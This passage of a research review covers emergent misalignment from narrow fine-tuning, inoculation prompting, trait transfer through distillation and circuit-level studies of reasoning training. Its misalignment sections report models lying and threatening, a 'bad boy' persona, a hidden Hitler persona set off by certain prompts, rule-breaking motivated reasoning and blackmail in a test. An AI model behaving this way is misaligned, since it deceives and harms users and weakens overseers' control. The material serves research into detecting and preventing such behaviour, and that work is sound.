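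One explanation is that the model learns about many kinds of character in pre-training. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so strengthening the features that represent a villain lowers the loss when the model is trained on bad advice. Villains also lie and threaten people, so those behaviours become more likely too.

The steering results are good evidence that these features can cause misaligned answers, but, as in Minder and colleagues' experiments, steering alone can't show that fine-tuning works mainly through them. Another result does support this explanation. When the researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for giving bad advice, it too became broadly misaligned, and its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. This training gave the model no written examples of that persona to copy, so much of the persona was probably already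 present in the model.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

### Reversing the effect

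Very little training reversed the effect in OpenAI's experiment. After 35 training updates, each on four examples of secure code, only 0.1% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the share to 0.5%. However, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the model trained on secure code, so training in a different subject had reduced the broad misalignment more than the original habit of writing insecure code.

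In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) doubt that recovery is so fast. They made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, and 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to reverse this. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. They studied only one model in detail, so their finding doesn't refute OpenAI's result, but it is a reason to check that result for similar differences.

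Further training on helpful examples can also leave some misalignment in place. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Its answers to ordinary questions were then almost perfectly aligned, but 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when it had to use the Python template, compared with none from the original model.

### Attempts to replicate the effect

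Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs on insecure code. When it appeared, the models had on average already learned 93% of the insecure coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect comes from overtraining and that developers can usually avoid it by stopping training earlier.

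The models that stayed aligned may have needed more training, since each run had only about 40 updates and could have ended too soon if misalignment appears late. The result also depends on the training examples. Reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned on the same test, and stopping early could not prevent this without making them much worse at the task they were trained on. This spread is less surprising, however, because medical advice is much closer to the test's questions about harm and safety.

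Newer models may be less susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) compared eight open models, whose susceptibility ranged across almost the whole scale. It was lowest in the two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, but the other six showed no consistent trend by release date. Two of the eight also lost more than five points of general ability, which can cause lower-quality answers to be scored as misaligned.

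### Inoculation prompting

If the request affects what a model learns from an answer, developers can change the request to influence what it learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

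In an experiment on emergent misalignment, models were trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When the instruction was removed after training, the models still wrote insecure code, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions than models trained without it. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention any flaw in the code had no such effect.

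Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the examples less surprising. As in the violin examples, the training signal for a token with probability p is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.90 with it. The instruction reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.10, so training puts much less pressure on the model to change its default language.

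To test this, they taught a Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as one that named the language. The effect was weaker in a matching test with "Alice", who wrote in capitals. The same explanation fits the class control, where the request already makes insecure code likely.

Wichers and colleagues developed the method independently in a paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In one of their tests, the training answers were playful and brief. When the training prompts included an instruction to be brief, the model learned to be playful but not to be brief. Training can also push the model away from a trait if the instruction draws out more of that trait than the training answers contain.

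In a 2026 follow-up, Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can hide a trait without removing it. GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers under the harmless instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and models trained on secure code did not.

A second experiment used 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, among about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions formatted like those 90 examples. Inoculating it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated these answers in most runs, but the rate rose to almost 100% when the researchers put the instruction back in the prompt. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the Hitler persona. A different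 inoculation prompt worked much better, and only instructions very close to it brought the persona back.

The rate of misaligned answers also depends on which model wrote the training answers. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under the inoculation prompt after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. When it had trained on its own answers, similar but harmless instructions no longer triggered misalignment.

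### Traits that pass from teacher to student

A model can also pick up a disposition from the reasoning in its training examples. In the forum post *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (30 November), Koghuashvili (2026) studied motivated reasoning, in which a model constructs arguments for an answer it already favours, even if a rule forbids that answer. The teacher model was a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to prefer gambles to guaranteed outcomes, and it sometimes rationalised breaking a rule against gambling. The original Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B and a distilled Llama model did the same after being fine-tuned on the teacher's reasoning and answers.

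The main experiment had six student models. Three learned from the original Qwen model and three from the motivated one. Each student was trained on one of three sets of examples. In one set, the dilemmas allowed either choice, so no answer could break a rule. Koghuashvili reports that motivated reasoning can transfer to a student even through such data.

This would be a problem for developers who check only final answers before training on them. But the study is small and was posted on a forum, and the transfer may have a simple explanation. The teacher's reasoning could contain one-sided arguments for gambling even where gambling was allowed, and a student that learned to prefer gambles might then rationalise them when a rule forbade them. The rise in harmful compliance after Ren and colleagues' maths training may likewise have come from patterns in the written working.

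Filtering out training examples does not always remove an unwanted trait. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini had acquired through supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in an artificial test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with those of another teacher model removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts did not. The new answers may have taught better behaviour, whereas deletion only removed some of the bad influence.

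Narrow training can also spread good behaviour to unrelated situations. Anthropic trained Claude on a small set of conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. Anthropic reports that this reduced Claude's rate of harmful actions to zero in a test of autonomous behaviour, even though the test required Claude to use tools and the training conversations included none.

### Why dispositions might spread more easily than skills

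Skills spread much less readily in most of the experiments on composition and reasoning, although none of them compared a skill with a disposition under matched conditions. Part of the difference may come from measurement. A slight increase in malice can show in a single sentence on almost any subject, whereas a slight improvement in logic raises a model's score on a new task only if the model also has the right facts and gets every step right.

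If a model already has features that represent villains, as the persona account proposes, training only has to make them more active to change its answers everywhere. Learning a new skill is harder because several operations have to work together in the right order. Emergent misalignment would then be an extreme case of elicitation, in which behaviour changes a lot but the model gains little new ability.

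Another possibility is that a general habit is easier to learn than one with exceptions. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. But Schreiber and Goldstein's models usually learned the narrow task first. The mixed-data experiments also show that a model can learn an exception when its training includes examples of good behaviour elsewhere.

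Fine-tuning might instead weaken earlier safety training, as the title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. In support of this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. But OpenAI's researchers found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so lost safety training can't be the whole cause.

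Li and colleagues question whether the spread is as unrestricted as it looks. They used the original model's activations to measure how far 822 test questions were from the training examples. The further a question was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which usually gives a stronger correlation than single questions would. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before the narrow training predict which questions will draw misaligned answers. On this account, dispositions follow the same rule as skills, but a larger number of everyday questions happen to be close to the training data.

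Li and colleagues also argue against a single evil persona. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, 4.48% of answers were misaligned. Removing the direction associated with that training reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found after training on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. These results refute the idea that every misaligned model shares one direction, but they are compatible with OpenAI's account, in which different training sets activate different combinations of persona features.

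None of the theories yet predicts the spread well. In *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, megasilverfist (2026) reports on a project that trained models to show more or less of each of 24 dispositions and measured the effect on all the others. Forecasts based on persona axes correlated with the results at 0.19, and forecasts based on human psychology at 0.30. Measurement noise limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.85.

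## What changes inside the model

Narrow training on bad advice seems to work largely through persona features that a model already has. Researchers have used similar tools to test whether better reasoning also comes from mechanisms already in the base model. Some found circuits that stay almost unchanged during training, and others found attention heads that seem to matter only after training. Much of the disagreement depends on how each study decides whether a mechanism is new.

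### The same circuit before and after fine-tuning

An early comparison, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), tested how well Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, keeps track of what is where. The model read a list of seven boxes and their contents, and then had to say what one of the boxes contained. The base model was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions with extra training on arithmetic reached 82%, although the task involves no arithmetic.

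To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers replaced the activations passing through one connection at a time with those from a run with different boxes and objects. They kept the 72 heads whose connections mattered most as the circuit, meaning the set of components that carries out the task together. When they replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, the circuit still gave 66% accuracy. Some heads in the circuit find where the text mentions the box, others pass that position on, and a final group reads the object there.

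In the arithmetic-trained versions, the same 72 heads reached 72% and 73% accuracy on their own, which is 88% and 89% of the full models' accuracy. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism. As further evidence, they copied the outputs of the object-reading heads from a fine-tuned model into the base model, which raised the base model's accuracy to the fine-tuned level.

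The original heads account for less of the improvement than those percentages suggest. Accuracy rose by 16 points, of which the 72 heads alone supply only six or seven. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in the arithmetic-trained models, they found 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so the training seems to have enlarged the mechanism without changing how it works.

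### Wrappers around old abilities

Fine-tuning can also make a very small change that hides an existing ability. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters, mostly a's, and then fine-tuned them to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, the b's always outnumbered the a's by one, so a model could count the a's and add one. Models that had rarely counted b's in pre-training apparently did this, because they did well only when that relation held.

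Removing 5 to 15 neurons from such a model restored its ability to count a's and made it worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small, local change from fine-tuning a wrapper.

They also tested models that write short stories. The models first learned to write stories with plot twists and were then fine-tuned to stop. In two of the fine-tuned versions, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as in a model that had never seen such stories in pre-training. The researchers then trained all of the models to write twists. After 30 updates, the share was 56% and 44% in the two fine-tuned versions, and 31% in the model that had never seen such stories in pre-training. The fine-tuning had evidently left some of the ability in place.

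However, these experiments made wrappers more likely, because the counting data offered a shortcut and the learning rate was often very low. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut, the model's attention changed. The results show that fine-tuning can leave an old ability almost intact, as in Sheikh's experiments on suppressed maths skills, but they don't show that it always does.

### Steering a base model to reason

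If reward training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, it should be possible to control that timing from outside the model. Venhoff and colleagues tried this with nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models were trained with rewards, starting directly from a Qwen2.5 base model. Four others were trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B received both kinds of training.

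The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features on each reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. With so few features, each came to represent a kind of step, such as checking a result or going back. For each kind of step, they then looked for a vector that would make the base model write what the reasoning model would have written next. They added a small network to set the strength of these vectors.

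The base model then solved new problems while the reasoning model read along. Where both models predicted the same next token, the base model simply continued. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined which kind of step was due, and the program added the matching vector to the base model's activations. The researchers measured success as

gap recovered = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

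The table shows results on MATH-500. ORZ stands for Open-Reasoner-Zero, the family of reward-trained models.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Base with steering | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Rewards | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Rewards | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Rewards | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1's solutions | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
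| R1-Distill-32B | R1's solutions | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three maths tests, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the reward-trained models while changing about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For models trained on example solutions, the paper reports that steering recovered 11% of the gap, a figure that appears to include QwQ-32B, since the other four models average 8%. The researchers conclude that reward training teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while training on a stronger model's solutions adds new ones.

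The steered model gets a lot of help, because the reasoning model is used to detect each point where the two would write something different. Knowing where to steer isn't enough, though. When the researchers steered at the right places but chose the kind of step at random, they recovered 20% to 28% of the gap in two of the models, compared with about 77% for the full method. A choice among 15 vectors also carries less than four bits of information, far too little to specify a solution.

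This is good evidence that the base models could already do many of the steps. The evidence is weaker for large models on hard problems, where steering the 7B and 32B models recovered only about half of the gap. The rest of the gap could come from new mechanisms, or the vectors may be too crude to bring out everything the base model can do. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty about the low figures for training on example solutions. But those figures fit Yue and colleagues' finding that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model however many tries both had.

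*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) also found that training a single vector to change the activations at one layer recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. This worked at many different layers. The rest of the network stayed the same, so the vector must have used computations that the weights already supported.

Training can also give a new use to a representation the base model already has. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a direction calculated from a base model's activations. Adding this direction to the reasoning model fine-tuned from that base model makes it go back over its work, but adding it to the base model doesn't.

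### A direction for reasoning

Models may also have a general direction that separates reasoning from recall. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, collected questions that need reasoning and questions that mainly need memory. They calculated

r = average activations for reasoning questions − average activations for memory questions

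using the activations at the last token of each question. In four model families, r separated the two kinds of question across subjects and languages. In three of the families, the base and instruction-tuned versions showed very similar patterns, so the direction probably formed in pre-training.

Adding a multiple of r to Gemma2-9B's activations raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro's reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, but raised its accuracy on GSM8K by only 1.6 points. Subtracting r raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro's memory questions by almost as much, but by only 1.1 points on a separate memory test. Since the large gains all came from one multiple-choice test, some of them may reflect better formatting of answers.

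The researchers also chose whether to add or subtract r based on the type of question, so the model didn't have to determine which was needed. Similarly, in the work of Minder and colleagues on context and memory, the model didn't have to judge its sources.

Suppressing the direction on problems that require reasoning is a better test. This lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered GSM8K school maths problems, than on the original GSM8K. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models partly remember the original problems and rely on the direction more when the numbers change.

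### Attention heads that appear after training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) present evidence of new structure after post-training in *Thinking Sparks!*. They estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributed to its output on maths problems, and kept the strongest connections as the model's circuit. They then compared the circuits from before and after post-training to find attention heads that appeared only afterwards.

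In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning added many heads, mostly in the middle and late layers. About half of them appeared within the first 100 updates, and most stayed to the end. GRPO added only a few heads at a time and later dropped many of them, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues think that reward training tries out different heads and keeps those that help, while supervised fine-tuning steadily builds new pathways. This agrees with the steering results.

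Researchers set the outputs of 5 to 10 heads to zero in two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to test whether the new heads matter. AMC, like AIME, is a set of competition problems.

| Heads disabled | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 81.9% |
| New after training | 26.6% | 59.0% | 53.3% | 78.3% |
| Only in the base model's circuit | 30.0% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 83.1% |
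| From a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

Without its new heads, the smaller model solved one fewer of the 30 AIME problems, and its AMC score fell by about seven points. But its AMC score fell by 13 points without heads that supposedly mattered only before training. The larger model solved four more AIME problems without its new heads.

The effect was much stronger in the models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. Disabling about ten of the new heads lowered every score sharply, often to nearly zero, so heads that had played no part in the base model's circuit became critical after training. But disabling the trivia heads also reduced the smaller model's scores to zero, so this doesn't show that the new heads specialise in reasoning. Some heads may be necessary for the model to write anything sensible.

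Changing the strength of heads also gave puzzling results. When the researchers strengthened one set of GRPO's new heads by 30% in the base model, its accuracy on maths problems rose from 56% to 60%. Accuracy also rose, from 56% to 63%, when they halved the strength of the same heads.

The conflict with the entity-tracking study is smaller than it appears, since both studies found extra heads after training. Prakash and colleagues checked what the added heads did and found that they had the same functions as the original ones. Park and colleagues counted every head outside the base model's circuit as new. A head that was just too weak to be included in the circuit before training, and slightly stronger afterwards, would therefore count as new even if its function stayed the same.

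The two models in each comparison also processed different text. The base model's circuit came from answers that began with words such as "To determine", and the reasoning model's from answers that began "Okay, so". Some new heads may respond to this change of style. Both studies may also be right about their own tasks, because naming the object in a box takes one token and a competition problem takes a long solution.

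### Why reward training may forget less

If reward training mostly reuses existing circuits, it should also do less damage to old abilities. To test this, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with either supervised fine-tuning or a variant of GRPO (*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*). In each model, they searched for a small set of attention heads that could change the answer when their activations were replaced with those from a different question.

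The original model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 attention heads. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning included 52% of those 297 heads, and the circuit after reward training included 68%. The reward-trained model also kept more of its earlier abilities than the fine-tuned model, even though its outputs differed more from the original model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that preserving circuits explains the retained abilities better than keeping the outputs similar does.

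The circuits are so large that some overlap would occur by chance. The fine-tuned model's circuit had about 265 heads, and a random set of that size would include 46% of the original circuit's heads. The fine-tuned circuit included 52%, only slightly more than chance, while the reward-trained model's circuit included 68%, well above its chance level of 51%. We would also need to know how well two searches of the same model agree, since an unreliable search could make an unchanged circuit look different.

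The model learned the science questions more slowly with reward training, which might explain why it changed less. But the difference remained between models with similarly high scores on the new task. The evidence is still a correlation in one model. A direct test would restore the lost heads' original activations and check whether the old abilities come back.

### Stronger connections throughout the network

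Instead of looking for a circuit, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured all the connections at once. If one component adds O to the input H of a later component, they estimate the connection's importance as

I(O, H) ≈ −⟨∇ₕL, O⟩

Here L is the model's loss on the first part of its own answer, ∇ₕL is the gradient of that loss with respect to H, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The formula approximates how much the loss would rise if the connection were removed. The researchers used only questions that both versions of a model answered correctly in a similar number of tokens.

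One study compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning with GRPO or PPO, the models' internal connections usually became more important on average, and that importance was usually spread more evenly among them. In DeepSeek's maths model, average importance rose by 4% to 19% on one set of competition problems, depending on how much of each answer the study analysed. On college maths, however, it fell slightly in three of four settings.

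The fourth pair, which used direct preference optimisation (DPO), showed little change in average importance. DPO trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers instead of answers the model generates during training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on newly generated answers makes the flow of information more flexible, but they had only one DPO model, and it differed from the others in more than its training method. The averages also can't show whether training strengthened an existing mechanism or created a new one.

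### Learning to play Tic-Tac-Toe

A simple game makes it easier to specify what a model should represent. Tic-Tac-Toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can find the best moves in all of them. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) rewarded three small models for choosing a best move and examined their activations throughout training.

The strongest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, improved from 8.0% to 75.6%. The untrained model had to answer in the same format, so formatting can't explain most of the gain. Supervised fine-tuning failed as a baseline because the models only repeated the prompt. On positions with at least five legal moves, the trained model was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random legal moves. It did almost as well on new positions as on those from training, even when the training set contained no rotated or reflected versions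 of the test positions.

The model's skill depended heavily on how the prompt presented the board. Accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board in characters instead of describing it in words. Replacing X and O with other symbols did much less harm. The model chose matching moves on rotated or reflected versions of the same board only about 57% of the time.

Nagar and Tan examined the model's activations using sparse autoencoders and a two-dimensional map. They measured how strongly boards with the same property grouped together, using an F statistic, which compares differences between groups with differences within them. They also trained probes on the raw activations. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

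| Property of the board | Grouping before | Grouping after | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as a need to block | 82 | 194 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Symmetry | 26 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Training made the stage of the game much more prominent inside the model, although probes could already identify it perfectly beforehand. Strategic information stayed weak. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model learned to rely more on what the prompt states, without forming more abstract ideas about the game.

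The drop on drawn boards supports this conclusion better than the internal evidence does. A model that represented only whose turn it was and how far the game had gone could not choose the best move three times out of four. The trained model also drew all 16 of its games against a small model from a frontier developer. It must have computed something about threats, even if the probes didn't find it.

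Nagar and Tan measured the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes planned ahead, for example by noting that a move would force the opponent to block. It described some boards wrongly but still chose the best move, so the written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how it chose.

The researchers used activation patching to find where the model's choice of move takes effect. They tested 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. Copying the activations just before the answer from the first board's run into the second's at layer 25 of 28 made the model give the first board's best move in 66 cases. Doing the same at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Altering the activation direction that represents whose turn it is also didn't change which player's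 move the model gave. The experiments therefore don't show that the changes in the middle layers caused the improvement.

All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and only the strongest showed a clear shift towards the stage of the game. A general strategy also has little chance to help in a single small game.

### Information that a model does not act on

The Tic-Tac-Toe probes also distinguished impossible boards from legal ones perfectly, though they may have relied partly on the number of pieces. The model kept playing on the impossible boards, but nobody had trained it to object to them. Failing to act on such information matters more when the task requires acting on it.

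Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 medical cases, 144 of them urgent. The model's answers flagged only 45% of the urgent cases, while a probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with a score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

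That figure exaggerates the gap, because it subtracts a detection rate from a different kind of score. The program that marked the answers also missed many warnings, and a better program raised the detection rate to 73%. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only where a case came from would therefore score about 0.83.

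The most successful steering method used the direction that separated the urgent cases the model had caught from those it had missed. At high strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. At ordinary strength, it corrected 5 and made the model miss 5. These counts cover only urgent cases, so they don't show whether steering also increased false alarms.

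Basu and colleagues found that changing features from a sparse autoencoder had no effect on any answer. They suggest that later layers compensated. But changing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak. They think training the weights might work better than steering, but they didn't test this.

### What a missing feature can mean

Altering a representation gives much better evidence that a model uses it than reading it does. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers could read the state of the board from the model's activations using probes. When they changed this internal representation of the board but left the list of moves alone, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which shows that the model was using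 the representation.

Even an accurate probe may add nothing to what the text and the model's answer already reveal. *Before the Choice* (2026) compared a probe with a simple predictor that used only the option the model had chosen and seven features of the text. On one test about the option the model hadn't chosen, the predictor was right 19.5% of the time and the probe 2.0%. According to the paper, the probe wasn't sensitive enough to rule out a representation of that option in the model.

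A feature can also be missing at one point because the model has not yet written the information down. In the parcel question, a probe at the end of the prompt might not detect 120, the number of parcels that left the depot. The model may calculate this number only when it writes "3 × 40 = 120", then read it back from its own text to subtract the 15 returns. Reward training could make the model write this line more often without changing what its activations contain at the end of the prompt. To detect such a change, researchers would have to measure activations throughout the written solution.
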